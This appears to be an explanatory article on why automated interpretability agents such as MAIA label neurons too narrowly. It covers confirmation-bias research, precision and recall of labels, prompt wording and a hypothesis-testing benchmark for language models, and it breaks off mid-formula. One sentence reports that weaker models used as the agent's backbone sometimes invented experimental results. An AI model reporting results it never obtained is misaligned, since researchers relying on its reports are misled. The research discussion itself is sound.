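# Confirmation bias in automated interpretability agents: stopping at one strong example and labelling neurons too narrowly

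## How neurons are labelled, and when a label is too narrow

Automated interpretability means using language models to explain the inner parts of other neural networks. A network contains many small units called neurons. For each input, such as an image or a word in a sentence, a neuron outputs a number called its activation. Most neurons output high numbers for a few kinds of input and low numbers or zero for everything else. A neuron's selectivity is the full set of inputs it responds to, and a label is a short proposed description of that set, such as "dogs". Networks have far too many neurons for people to label by hand, so researchers use language models and, increasingly, interpretability agents, which are language models that choose and run their own experiments before writing a label.

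An interpretability agent can label a neuron too narrowly if it finds one input that activates the neuron very strongly, forms a guess that fits that input, tests a few similar inputs, and stops. The label then covers only part of what activates the neuron. The developers of MAIA, an agent for vision models, reported a case of this in 2024. Psychologists know the same error in people as a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to seek or interpret evidence so that it supports a hypothesis one already holds. Their research is useful here mainly because it identifies when a run of successful tests provides no support for the hypothesis.

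### From top exemplars to experiments

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit as anything in a network that yields a single number per input. Besides neurons, this includes features, which are directions in the space of a layer's activations. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second, much wider network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of active units. They label features in the same way as neurons. According to the paper, a good label describes both which inputs cause a high activation and which do not.

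The early automated method labelled each neuron in one pass. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), summarises the best-known version, which Bills and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2023. The OpenAI team ran GPT-2 XL, a fairly small language model, on 50,000 texts and kept the 20 with the highest activations for each neuron. These are the neuron's top exemplars, where an exemplar is an input that serves as an example of what activates a neuron. GPT-4 used them to write a short label. A separate GPT-4 call, given only the label, then predicted the neuron's activations on some test text, and the team scored the label by how well the predictions correlated with the real activations. The team used top exemplars because they gave better labels than random texts did. But the model that writes the label has no way to check it, so if the top 20 texts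 happen to share a detail that isn't needed to activate the neuron, that detail may well end up in the label.

An agent can check a label by running experiments. As Atkinson and Feucht describe it, MAIA can find the images in a dataset that activate a neuron most, generate new images from a text prompt, edit an existing image, and log each result to inform the next experiment. In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a comparable agent for the features of language models. It starts from ten top exemplars and four rival explanations. For each explanation, a language model writes a text that should activate the feature, and the system measures the feature's actual activation. A language model then accepts, rejects or refines the explanation, or keeps it and tries a different text.

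By 2026, agents of this kind do more than write labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes agents that choose their own analysis tools and use them to explain a model's internals, look for deceptive behaviour, and change what the model does. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) presents a system that first searches the Gemma-2 models for features worth explaining and then keeps several competing hypotheses about each one. It is still unclear whether looking inside a model helps. Barez and colleagues cite work in which current mechanistic tools gave agents no clear gain over studying the model's inputs and outputs alone. They also point out that a single explainer model can repeat the same systematic error across every feature it labels, and that a safety team selecting features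 by their descriptions will overlook a harmful one whose description looks benign, as it easily can when the label is too narrow.

### Precision and recall of a label

"Too narrow" has an exact meaning once a label counts as a prediction. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, read a label as the claim that the neuron activates on all the inputs that fit it and on no others. Such a claim can fail in two directions, and each has its own measure:

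$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{inputs that fit the label and activate the neuron}}{\text{inputs that fit the label}}$$

$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{inputs that fit the label and activate the neuron}}{\text{inputs that activate the neuron}}$$

Precision is low when the label covers inputs that don't activate the neuron, and recall is low when the neuron activates on inputs the label doesn't cover. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is low unless both are reasonably high. These scores require a cut-off for what counts as active. Huang and colleagues use any activation above zero, while other researchers use a top percentile.

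Suppose a neuron in a vision model responds to round objects, and 100 images in a set of 1,000 activate it. An agent that has seen a striking example proposes the label "red ball underwater", while someone else proposes "round objects".

| Label (invented neuron) | Images that fit | Of these, active | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "red ball underwater" | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
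| "round objects" | 120 | 90 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

Every image that fits the narrow label activates the neuron, but the label leaves out 96 of the 100 images that do. Anyone who compared the labels only on precision would prefer the narrow one to the better one.

Oikarinen and colleagues make the same point with a toy neuron for pets, where "dog" gets perfect precision and a recall of 0.67, while "animal" gets perfect recall and a precision of 0.5. They think most real failures are labels that are either too narrow, like "dog", or too broad, like "animal". Their example of a label that is too narrow is "black cat" for a neuron that activates on all cats. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The paper also counts a label that names just one of those things as too narrow, even though no single broader concept would fix it.

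The best-known figures for real neurons are old, but they show that low recall is not rare. Huang and colleagues sampled 300 of the labels GPT-4 wrote for neurons in GPT-2 XL, choosing from those that scored best on OpenAI's own test. On average, precision was 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56, so even these labels missed half of the inputs that activated their neurons. Labels that miss inputs can also be too broad. The label "days of the week" was too broad because its neuron activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and too narrow because the neuron also activated in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

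### Wason's 2-4-6 task

Wason (1960), *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, describes an experiment built around this kind of error. The psychologist Peter Wason told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule he had in mind. To find the rule, they wrote down their own triples, with a reason for each, and he told them after each one whether it fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident of it. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order". Seeing 2, 4, 6 brings to mind a much more specific rule, such as "increasing by two", and every triple that fits that rule also fits Wason's.

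Six of the 29 students got the rule right at their first announcement. Twenty-two first announced a wrong rule, nearly always one that was correct but too narrow ("increasing in intervals of two", "consecutive even numbers"), and one announced nothing. Students who were right the first time had tried 8.0 triples on average, compared with 3.68 for those who were wrong. For every triple that agreed with a reason they had written down, they had tried 1.79 that clashed with one, compared with 0.24 for those who were wrong. In 18 of the 22 wrong cases, the student's reason for the first triple was all or part of the announced rule. After Wason told students that a rule was wrong, their next triple still fitted it more than half the time.

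The same students tested the wrong kind of triple and stopped early, so the results can't separate the effects of these two faults. But the logic of the task implies that more tests of the same kind would not have corrected their mistake. Wason illustrates this with a set of 81 cards showing coloured shapes. Suppose the correct concept is "red figures", which covers 27 cards, and a person guesses "red circles", which covers nine. If they test only red circles, every test will succeed, because every red circle is a red figure. Yet "red circles" has a precision of 1.0 and a recall of only one third.

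Wason also notes that the triple 6, 4, 2 breaks both the guess "increasing by two" and the true rule, so it can't disprove the guess. Only a triple that fits the true rule but breaks the guess can do that, such as 2, 4, 7. Similarly, a photograph of a wall clock could disprove the invented neuron's label, "red ball underwater", but the agent would learn almost nothing from a photograph of an empty wall, even though it also falls outside the label.

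### What positive and negative tests can reveal

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, distinguish two kinds of test. A positive test tries an input that the current hypothesis predicts will have the property, and a negative test tries one that it predicts will not. People rely heavily on positive tests. They show that whether this is a problem depends on how the set of cases that fit the hypothesis, H, relates to the set that fit the true rule, R.

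There are five possible relations. To keep the table simple, we assume for now that the invented neuron activates on every round object and nothing else.

| Relation | Example of H | Positive tests | Negative tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| H equals R | "round objects" | cannot refute H | cannot refute H |
| H lies wholly inside R | "red ball underwater" | cannot refute H | refute H on any active input outside it |
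| H wholly surrounds R | "objects with a curved edge" | refute H on any inactive input inside it | cannot refute H |
| H and R partly overlap | "red objects" | can refute H | can refute H |
| H and R are disjoint | "square tiles" | always refute H | can refute H |

Positive tests cannot reveal the error in the second row, where H lies wholly inside R. A positive test picks an input from inside H, so the input is also in R and the neuron activates, as predicted. A thousand red balls underwater would all activate it. Refuting H with a positive test would take an input that is in H but not in R, and none exists. Only a negative test, which picks an input from outside H, can find the inputs in R that show H is too small.

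Klayman and Ha point out that a tester usually can't know which row applies. An agent that starts from an exemplar can at least rule out the last row, since its first guess fits an input that activates the neuron. But starting this way makes the second row likely, because a guess based on one vivid example tends to include that example's details. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) uses this effect in guessing games for language models, where the opening examples all come from a small part of the true category.

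The analysis also applies to how agents decide that a label is finished. The system of Han and colleagues accepts an explanation when text written to activate the feature does so strongly. This is a positive test, so an explanation that is too narrow would pass it. Starting from four rival explanations gives some protection, since the final description can combine several that passed. Generative accuracy, which measures whether text written from the explanation activates the feature, is also based on positive tests, so excessive narrowness lowers a label's score little or not at all. At layer 23 of the model GPT-OSS-20b, generative accuracy rose from 0.12 for the one-pass labels of the website Neuronpedia to 0.67, while predictive accuracy on held-out text rose only from 0.52 to 0.68.

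### The same example with probabilities

Real neurons are noisy, so a single test seldom refutes a label outright, but the argument still holds when stated in probabilities. For the invented neuron, we can assign a probability of 0.5 each to the narrow hypothesis ("red ball underwater") and the broad one ("round objects").

The agent tests another red ball underwater. Both hypotheses predict an activation with probability 0.95. The neuron activates, and by Bayes' rule the narrow hypothesis now has probability

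$$\frac{0.5\times 0.95}{0.5\times 0.95+0.5\times 0.95}=0.5,$$

exactly where it began. Ten more red balls would leave it there.

Now the agent tests a wall clock. Under the narrow hypothesis a clock activates the neuron with probability 0.05, under the broad one with probability 0.90. If the neuron activates, the broad hypothesis rises to

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.90}{0.5\times 0.90+0.5\times 0.05}=\frac{0.450}{0.475}\approx 0.95.$$

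If it stays quiet, the narrow hypothesis rises to about 0.90 instead. The clock is a good test whichever way it comes out.

Klayman and Ha derive a general formula for the expected change in belief from a test, $2(z-\varepsilon)\,p$. $p$ is the current probability of the hypothesis, $z$ is the overall chance that its prediction fails, and $\varepsilon$ is the chance that the prediction would fail through noise even if the hypothesis were the best possible one. For the red ball, $z$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.05, so the expected change is zero. For the clock, $z$ is 0.475 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, so the expected change is 0.425.

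A run of red balls probably feels like progress because it does count against some rival hypotheses. We can add a third hypothesis, that the neuron responds to nothing in particular and activates on any image with probability 0.10, and start all three at a probability of one third. One red ball that activates the neuron then raises the narrow hypothesis from 0.33 to 0.475. It raises the broad one by the same amount, but an agent that never wrote the broad one down would see only its favourite become more probable.

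### When positive tests are the right ones

Agents need positive tests as well as negative ones, because only positive tests can expose a hypothesis that is too broad, as the third row of the table shows. Klayman and Ha therefore argue against simply running more negative tests. Han and colleagues report an example from the model Qwen3-4b, where Neuronpedia had labelled a feature as responding to English negative contractions with "n't". Texts containing "won't" and "don't", which are positive tests of that label, did not activate the feature. It turned out to respond to "can't".

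Positive tests also have an advantage when the property is rare, as it is for most neurons. Write $p(t)$ for the share of all inputs that activate the neuron and $p(h)$ for the share that fit the label. Let $z^+$ be the chance that a positive test reveals an error and $z^-$ the chance that a negative test does, with inputs drawn at random from inside and outside the label. The definitions alone give

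$$z^+ = 1-\frac{p(t)}{p(h)}+z^-\,\frac{1-p(h)}{p(h)}.$$

When a label covers about as many inputs as activate the neuron, $p(h)\approx p(t)$, this reduces to $z^+\approx z^-\,(1-p(t))/p(t)$. If one input in ten activates the neuron, a positive test is nine times as likely as a negative one to reveal an error. They compare looking for activations among the inputs the label excludes to searching for a needle in a haystack.

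For the invented neuron, the kind of test that finds more errors depends on the label. With "round objects", 30 of the 120 images that fit are inactive, so a positive test finds an error a quarter of the time, while a random negative test finds one in 10 cases out of 880, or about 1%. With "red ball underwater", a positive test never finds an error, while a random negative test finds one in 96 cases out of 996, or about 10%. The rule that favours positive tests depends on the label being roughly the right size, and "red ball underwater" is 25 times too small.

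Positive testing is therefore not an error in itself, and Klayman and Ha think that much of what psychologists had called confirmation bias is this default habit, which serves people well in many ordinary situations. They cite a version of Wason's task in which Tweney and colleagues (1980) named both groups of triples, "DAX" for those that fitted the rule and "MED" for the rest. Participants found the rule much more often, although they ran even fewer negative tests than usual. They treated DAX and MED as two hypotheses and ran positive tests on each, and a positive test of the MED rule also served as a negative test of the DAX rule.

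It is easier to catch a narrow label by checking it against inputs that already activate the neuron than by guessing at images outside it. Klayman and Ha distinguish tests like this, which start from known cases, from tests that start from the hypothesis. The chance that checking an activating input exposes an error is one minus the label's recall, while the chance for an ordinary positive test is one minus the label's precision. For "red ball underwater", checking an activating input has a 96% chance of exposing an error, against about 10% for a random negative test. Only four images in the set fit the label, so an agent that looked carefully at the top ten exemplars would find at least six that don't. The method is weaker where the dataset holds many near-copies of the striking case, since the top exemplars may then all be red balls. The agent then has to sample from lower activations or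 generate an image outside the label, such as the wall clock.

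## The MAIA agent and the underwater image

MAIA can generate images that fall outside its current label, such as a wall clock or a ball on a lawn. In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) describe how the agent works and report the case in which it stopped too early. They also published MAIA's full instructions, so readers can check them for wording that may have encouraged the mistake.

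### How MAIA labels a neuron

MAIA consists of GPT-4V, a 2023 OpenAI model that accepts images as well as text, together with a prompt and a library of tools. GPT-4V acts by writing short Python programs. The surrounding software runs them and returns the resulting images and activations. A labelling run goes like this:

1. GPT-4V reads a description of the tools and then the task, which is to describe the visual concepts that "maximally activate" one neuron in a vision model.
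2. It often begins by retrieving the neuron's 15 top exemplars from the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The tool darkens each image except for the region where the neuron responds most.
3. It summarises what the images have in common and writes a numbered list of hypotheses.
4. It tests the hypotheses on new images. It can write a text prompt for the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.5, or have the image editor InstructPix2Pix change one thing in a picture. It then measures the neuron's activation on each result.
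5. It saves results in an experiment log, revises its list of hypotheses, and returns to step 4.
6. When it is confident of an answer, it writes a longer description and one or more short labels.

GPT-4V decides for itself when to move to step 6.

MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* describes a successful MAIA run. The neuron's exemplars showed people in formal dress and close-ups of chins and necks. MAIA listed facial expressions, chins and neckties as hypotheses and tested each one separately. When it added a bow tie to an image of a face, the neuron's activation rose. The edit was meant to change nothing else, so the result suggested that the neuron was responding to the tie rather than the face.

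### The underwater case

In an appendix on failures, under the heading "Confirmation Bias", Rott Shaham and colleagues describe what can happen when MAIA generates an image that activates a neuron more strongly than the exemplars do. MAIA then labels the neuron to fit that one image, without checking whether a more general label would also fit. In their example, the image was an underwater scene. MAIA ran no tests after generating it and gave a description that they call overly specific.

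*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* gives one example of MAIA stopping early and labelling a neuron too narrowly, and its appendix says only that this "sometimes" happens. The paper reports no follow-up experiment on the neuron, so "overly specific" is a judgement and not a measured recall. Stopping this early may not be typical. According to the project page, MAIA often runs many more experiments than the published excerpts show. Rott Shaham and colleagues also had eight interpretability researchers label a quarter of the neurons with the same prompt and tools. These researchers took a median of seven rounds per neuron and as many as 39 for the hard ones, but the paper gives no matching count for MAIA.

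MAIA could have checked the underwater label against the 15 exemplars without running any new experiments. If most of the exemplars showed scenes on dry land, the label was too narrow.

MAIA could also have replaced the water with a lawn and measured the activation again. The project page describes image editing as a way to test whether the neuron's response requires a certain feature. One edit would not have been enough, though, because Rott Shaham and colleagues found that the editing model, InstructPix2Pix, sometimes fails to remove an object, changes the wrong one, or alters too much of the picture. They therefore tell MAIA to ask for replacements ("replace the bowtie with a plain shirt") instead of removals. Several edits, or a few newly generated scenes on land, would have given a more reliable answer.

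### Wording that may have encouraged the error

The most suspicious instruction in the prompt is "Only update your hypotheses if image activation values are higher than previous experiments." Suppose the exemplars for the invented round-object neuron are clocks, wheels and plates with activations between 7 and 10, and MAIA then generates a red ball underwater that reaches 12. Since 12 is a new high, the rule allows MAIA to update its hypothesis, and it adopts "red ball underwater". If it then tests a wall clock and measures 9, that is strong evidence against the narrow label, because the clock has clearly activated the neuron. But 9 is lower than 12, so under the rule MAIA keeps the label.

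The same rule would also make a label that is too broad hard to correct. If the label predicts a strong activation and the neuron barely activates, that low activation can't lead to an update. Taken literally, the sentence lets MAIA change its list of hypotheses only after a new highest activation. Perhaps the developers wanted to stop MAIA from pursuing weak responses, but they don't explain the rule.

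According to the tool description for the experiment log, retrieving the exemplars can set an activation threshold, and the log then includes an instruction to continue experimenting if activations fall below it. An image that activates the neuron more strongly than the exemplars presumably clears this threshold. MAIA would then no longer see this instruction, even though it hasn't yet compared the image with anything.

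The prompt also includes an instruction to make the final description "very specific", for example "dogs running on the grass" rather than "dog". Several of the prompt's example labels combine an object with its setting, such as "the blue sky background behind a bridge". If a neuron responds to all dogs, an agent that followed this advice would label it too narrowly.

The task was to find concepts that "maximally activate" the neuron, which covers the top of its activation range and not its full selectivity. Rott Shaham and colleagues acknowledge this limit when they describe an experiment in which people used the labels to predict activations. They note that the labels cover only concepts that strongly activate a neuron, which is too little information to characterise all of its activity. If a label leaves out moderate activations, this is therefore partly because the task did not include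 them.

Much of the prompt pushes the other way. It includes instructions to

- test both general and specific concepts,
- write hypotheses at different levels of abstraction,
- summarise the activating images without being swayed by earlier hypotheses,
- test every hypothesis on the list, and
- answer only after multiple experiments have supported the hypothesis.

The description must be "complete" as well as specific. These requirements did not prevent the underwater label. One possible reason is that MAIA has to judge when a hypothesis has enough support, whereas the threshold and the comparison with earlier activations are numerical checks that an image with a record activation passes.

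This explanation is an inference from the text. The developers did not run MAIA with the suspect sentences removed, and GPT-4V might have stopped early under any prompt. There is some evidence that incidental wording can steer this kind of agent. When the developers replaced GPT-4V with LLaVA-Next or Gemini 1.0 Pro, both models often copied code from the examples in the tool descriptions and generated "a dog standing on the grass" instead of designing their own tests. But those models were much weaker than GPT-4V and sometimes invented experimental results, so their behaviour is a poor guide to GPT-4V's. It would be fairly simple to test the explanation directly by running MAIA on the same neurons with and without the sentence about updating, then counting how many labels fail to fit the neuron's own exemplars.

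### What the tool ablation tested

Rott Shaham and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see how much each one matters, but they varied MAIA's tools and not its instructions. One version could only retrieve exemplars, and another could only generate images. A third used DALL-E 3, a stronger image generator, in place of Stable Diffusion. To score each label, they had a language model pick image prompts that fitted it, generated the images, and averaged the neuron's activation on them.

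Both versions of MAIA that lacked a tool still produced usable labels, but neither matched the full system on average. Rott Shaham and colleagues conclude that MAIA works best when it starts from exemplars and then tests generated images. Using DALL-E 3 improved the results further, and they take this to suggest that the quality of the tools limits MAIA more than its ability to use them does.

The appendix gives these average activations:

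| Vision model | ImageNet | Stable Diffusion v1.5 | DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 3.53 | 3.56 | 4.64 |
| DINO | 1.48 | 1.98 | 1.88 |
| CLIP | 2.34 | 3.62 | 4.34 |

The column headings name only the source of the images, so they don't show whether the runs with generated images also had exemplars. DALL-E 3 helped on two of the three models and made little difference on DINO. Some of its advantage may come from the scoring, since DALL-E 3 also generated the test images.

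The version without exemplars had no threshold for the log to use and no exemplar record to beat, so it removed one of the pressures suspected in the underwater case. It also removed the photographs that could have exposed a narrow label. The score couldn't separate these effects because, like generative accuracy, it does little to penalise a narrow label.

### Why a record activation is weak evidence about selectivity

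An image can produce a record activation because it contains what the neuron responds to, because its other details happen to raise the activation, or both. An agent that searches for the highest activation tends to find images where both are true. The extra details then look important, even though the neuron would have activated without them.

Suppose the invented neuron's activations on round objects follow a normal distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and anything above 5 counts as active. Suppose also that water in the scene raises the mean by 3, and that 2% of the images of round objects show water. The neuron is then active on about 99.4% of the dry round objects and practically all of the wet ones, so water has almost no effect on whether it is active.

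The picture changes if we look only at images above 16. A dry round object gets there with a probability of 0.00135 and a wet one with a probability of 0.0668. Among the images above 16, the share that show water is therefore

$$\frac{0.02\times 0.0668}{0.02\times 0.0668+0.98\times 0.00135}\approx 0.50.$$

The same calculation at other cut-offs shows how the share grows:

| Images of round objects with activation above | Share that show water |
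|---|---|
| 5 (all active images) | 2% |
| 10 | 4% |
| 13 | 13% |
| 16 | 50% |

An agent that describes an image from the bottom row has a 50% chance of seeing water, although 98% of the round objects that activate the neuron are dry. The same happens with any other detail that adds a little to the activation, such as a colour or a kind of lighting. The images with the highest activations tend to combine several of these details, so an accurate description of such an image will mention them all.

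Generated images probably make the problem worse. MAIA can write prompts that build on its best result so far and combine details that rarely occur together in photographs. Stable Diffusion sometimes adds things the prompt didn't mention or leaves out things it did, so the highest activation may come from a difference the prompt didn't specify.

A record still shows that the image contains something the neuron responds to, and water does increase the invented neuron's response to round objects. The mistake is to conclude that the neuron responds only to things underwater. To tell these claims apart, an agent has to measure the response to the same object with and without water, or look at images from lower in the activation range. MAIA can add or remove the water with its image tools, but its exemplar tool returns only the top 15 images, which makes it harder to look lower in the range. The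 tool's description adds to the problem by describing these images as giving "good coverage" of the neuron's behaviour.

### Is it confirmation bias?

Rott Shaham and colleagues classify the underwater case as confirmation bias, but in their introduction they list confirmation bias and drawing conclusions from small samples as separate pitfalls. MIT CSAIL also separates them. It says MAIA shows confirmation bias when it wrongly confirms its initial hypothesis, and overfits to a particular experiment when it draws a premature conclusion from minimal evidence.

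The underwater case fits the description of overfitting better than that of confirmation bias. MAIA based its final label on its latest image, whereas an agent attached to its first hypothesis would more likely have kept a label based on the exemplars. There is also no sign that MAIA misread a result or looked for more underwater scenes to support its view. It stopped testing after that image, so "premature stopping" is a more exact name.

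The original name, "confirmation bias", is defensible because MAIA used the same image twice, first to form its hypothesis and then as proof of it. MAIA also stopped early, as Wason's students did. But the students had also chosen the wrong kind of test, and the underwater case doesn't show what MAIA would have tested next.

The remedy depends on which problem MAIA has. If it misreads its results, a second opinion on the images might help. If it stops too early, it needs a reason to keep testing, and the extra tests must include images that don't fit the label.

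Confirmation bias in the strict sense could still enter through the experiment log. MAIA chooses which results to save and can't use unsaved ones in later experiments. Rott Shaham and colleagues suggest it might save, for example, data that clearly support or refute a hypothesis. If it saved only the supporting data, its log would contain no evidence against the hypothesis. The researchers report no case of this, but saving every result automatically would prevent it.

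### A second model that can't see the hypotheses

MAIA has one tool designed to limit confirmation bias. The tool sends images to a new instance of GPT-4V that has no access to the earlier experiments. The new instance either describes the highlighted region of each image or summarises what a group of images has in common. MIT CSAIL presents the tool as the researchers' remedy for wrongly confirmed hypotheses.

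The tool addresses the risk that MAIA's hypothesis will bias how it interprets an image. For example, if MAIA's hypothesis is that a neuron responds to neckties, and a blurry picture of a collar produces a high activation, MAIA might interpret the picture as showing a tie. A model that hasn't been given the hypothesis won't be biased by it, and its description may draw attention to the collar.

A model that had not been given the hypotheses would have helped much less with the underwater image. It would have correctly described an underwater scene, and a label based on that description would still have been too narrow. Summarising what images have in common can filter out incidental details, but only when there are several images that differ in those details. A single image doesn't provide that comparison.

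The highlighting gives some protection, because the second model focuses on the part of the image where the neuron responds most. The description may therefore leave out water outside that region. But water surrounding an object can easily fall within the region, and it may have raised the activation there.

MAIA also chooses when to use the tool. Rott Shaham and colleagues observed that it does so when earlier hypotheses have failed or when the images show complex combinations of content. Neither condition applies when a record activation seems to settle the question. Even when MAIA requests a description, the second model does not control whether the experiments continue. For now, the developers rely on people to catch these errors. They write that MAIA needs human supervision and that absence of evidence from it is not evidence of absence. A label that doesn't mention dry land is therefore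 no reason to think the neuron doesn't respond to it.

### A task with explicit rules for stopping

In another experiment, Rott Shaham and colleagues gave MAIA much stricter rules about when to stop. They trained ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, to recognise four dog breeds in Spawrious, a dataset of generated images. In the training images, each breed usually appears with a particular background, such as snow or jungle. The pairings are different in the test images, so a classifier that relies on backgrounds does badly.

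The classifier has 512 neurons in its final layer. The researchers selected the 50 most informative with a sparsity penalty, which pushes most neurons' weights to zero during fitting. MAIA then had to classify each one as SELECTIVE, meaning the neuron responds to one breed across a variety of settings, or SPURIOUS.

The prompt for this task counts a neuron as active if the tool highlights a region of the image, even if the activation is low. MAIA may answer SPURIOUS once it has several pieces of evidence that the neuron responds to more than one breed or to something other than a dog. It doesn't have to work out what the neuron does respond to. To answer SELECTIVE, it must find that the neuron responds to one breed across many contexts and to no other breed. MAIA should run more experiments if it sees any sign of a problem, and lean towards SPURIOUS if it is unsure.

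These rules would count against a label like the underwater one. A weak response to a second breed is evidence, even if it falls far below the record. The alternatives are also easy to list, since the prompt names four breeds and five settings, for 20 combinations. Rott Shaham and colleagues found that MAIA often tested all four breeds in different environments. When the exemplars all had the same background, it tested whether the background mattered.

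MAIA judged 22 of the 50 neurons SELECTIVE. The researchers then fitted a simple classifier to those 22 and compared it with classifiers that used other sets of neurons. They chose two of these sets using descriptions from MILAN, an older model that describes a neuron from its exemplars in one pass, and from GPT-4V used in the same way. In each case, they kept the neurons whose descriptions mentioned dogs and not backgrounds.

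| How the neurons were chosen | Neurons | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, all neurons | 512 | 0.731 |
| Sparsity penalty, top 50 | 50 | 0.779 |
| Random choice from the 50 | 22 | 0.705 |
| Sparsity penalty, top 22 | 22 | 0.757 |
| MILAN descriptions of exemplars | 23 | 0.786 |
| GPT-4V descriptions of exemplars | 23 | 0.690 |
| MAIA's experiments | 22 | 0.837 |

MAIA's choice did best, and the small size of the set can't explain the gain, because other sets of about the same size did worse. A sparsity penalty fitted on balanced data, where breeds and backgrounds are not linked, reached 0.865 with 22 neurons, but MAIA had no access to such data. GPT-4V is the model that runs MAIA, yet when it worked from exemplars alone, its choices did slightly worse than random ones. This suggests that MAIA's experiments made much of the difference. The comparison isn't conclusive, because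 the researchers selected the GPT-4V neurons by hand from short descriptions, while MAIA applied detailed criteria itself.

The result is encouraging for explicit stopping rules, but it is not a controlled test of them, because nobody ran MAIA on the same 50 neurons without the rules. The task also differed from ordinary labelling in its definition of an active neuron, its short list of alternatives, and its restriction to two possible answers. The final classifier's accuracy doesn't show how many of the 28 rejected neurons were selective, and a rule that favours SPURIOUS when in doubt will probably reject some selective ones.

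The prompt for this task still includes the sentence that allows updates only when activations rise. That sentence clearly doesn't ruin every experiment that uses it. The explicit instruction to count low activations may have outweighed it here.

### Later versions of the prompt

Rott Shaham and colleagues added trials of LLaVA-Next and Gemini 1.0 Pro when they revised their paper in February 2025, but they kept the same neuron-labelling prompt and GPT-4V backbone. They list two updates in the README of their public code, the first release in July and the addition of synthetic neurons in August, and mention no change to the prompt.

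The group changed the wording in its next agent. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, adapted MAIA to study the outputs of image classifiers and replaced GPT-4V with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They prompt the agent to update its hypotheses according to the images and their scores, without requiring the scores to rise. They no longer ask for a "very specific" description, and they replaced MAIA's experiment log with a general display function. They don't say that they made these changes because of the underwater case. They also added a separate check on the agent's conclusions, so comparing the two agents can't isolate the effect of the wording.

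*AnyBottle* (2026) uses MAIA to label visual concepts and includes a shortened system prompt for models that run locally and can process less text. The agent's instructions are to run small experiments, with one to three image prompts or edits at a time, and to update its hypotheses after seeing the results. The prompt doesn't require activations to rise first. But the agent is to stop "when confident", with no mention of multiple experiments, and to return a "specific visual concept". After 25 rounds, the agent receives a further prompt to conclude, but the system prompt sets no minimum number of tests, so an agent that was confident after one underwater image could still stop there.

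## Language models guessing hidden categories

The underwater case is one run on one neuron, so it can't show how often language models settle on a narrow guess, or what they would test if they kept going. Bertolazzi and colleagues studied both questions with FalsifyBench, their set of guessing games. Like the underwater case, the games lead the player towards a first guess that is too narrow, though they involve no neurons.

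### How a game works

The categories come from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy, with "mammal" below "vertebrate" and "vertebrate" below "animal". Each game has a broad target category, such as "animal", and a narrower one inside it, such as "vertebrate". The player, a language model, gets three items from the narrower category and has at most 20 turns to name the broad one.

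On each turn, the player either tests items or guesses the category. To test, it proposes three new items and states its current hypothesis and its reasons. A separate instance of the same model, which is given the target category, answers "Conform" if all three items belong to it and "Do not conform" otherwise. To guess, the player names a category and is told whether it is correct, and the game ends if it is.

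Bertolazzi and colleagues generated 17,905 games and selected 100, partly to avoid obscure words. The target categories were "animal", "artifact", "body part", "food" and "plant". Twelve models played all 100 games. Some were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and the rest were instruction-tuned models.

The model instance that answered the player also classified each test as positive or negative, based on what the player expected. Bertolazzi and colleagues call the share of positive tests "confirmation bias".

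### One negative test that broke a narrow guess

In a game that GPT-5.2-Chat won, the target was "body part" and the three opening items were sense organs: a thermoreceptor, a lateral line (which fish use to sense movement in water) and a third eye. The model's first hypothesis was roughly "specialized sensory organs", and it tested three more sense organs. All three fit the target because every sense organ is a body part.

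On turn 2 the player tried a retina, a cochlea and a nerve cell. This was a negative test, because a nerve cell is not a sense organ. The answer was "Do not conform", presumably because a single cell didn't count as a body part. This result fitted the narrow hypothesis, so it did not rule the hypothesis out. Turn 3 showed only that organs for familiar senses, such as taste buds, also belonged to the category. On turn 4 the player guessed "sensory organs or sensory receptors" and learned that this was wrong.

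Two turns later the player tested a heart, a kidney and a lung, although its stated hypothesis was still about sensory perception. All three fit the hidden category, which ruled out that hypothesis, and on turn 7 it correctly guessed "anatomical body parts".

An interpretability agent would probably have stopped at turn 4. By then the model was confident in its answer, three rounds of tests had supported it, and with a real neuron nobody would have rejected it. The test that disproved the hypothesis came only after the rejection.

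### Which players won

GPT-5.2-Chat won 75% of its games and GPT-OSS-120B won 68%. The best instruction-tuned model, DeepSeek-V3.1, won 41%, and the others won between 33% and 35%. Two small reasoning models, GPT-5-Nano (12%) and Qwen3.5-9B (21%), did worse than all the instruction-tuned models.

The models that won more often mostly ran a smaller share of positive tests. Positive tests made up 24% of the total for GPT-OSS-20B, 27% for GPT-5.2-Chat and 39% for GPT-5-Mini, compared with 66% to 82% for the instruction-tuned models. Across the twelve models, the Spearman correlation between this share and the success rate was −0.779 (p = 0.003). The pattern also held within models. For example, GPT-5.2-Chat ran about 20% positive tests in the games it won and 50% in the games it lost.

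Since each model also answered its own player's tests, a model with a poor grasp of the categories might have lost through bad answers. To check this, a human annotator reviewed one test answer and one guess answer per game. Most models were right 85% to 95% of the time. Bertolazzi and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression to all 1,200 games:

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{win}) = 1.955 - 4.148\,b - 0.123\,e + u$$

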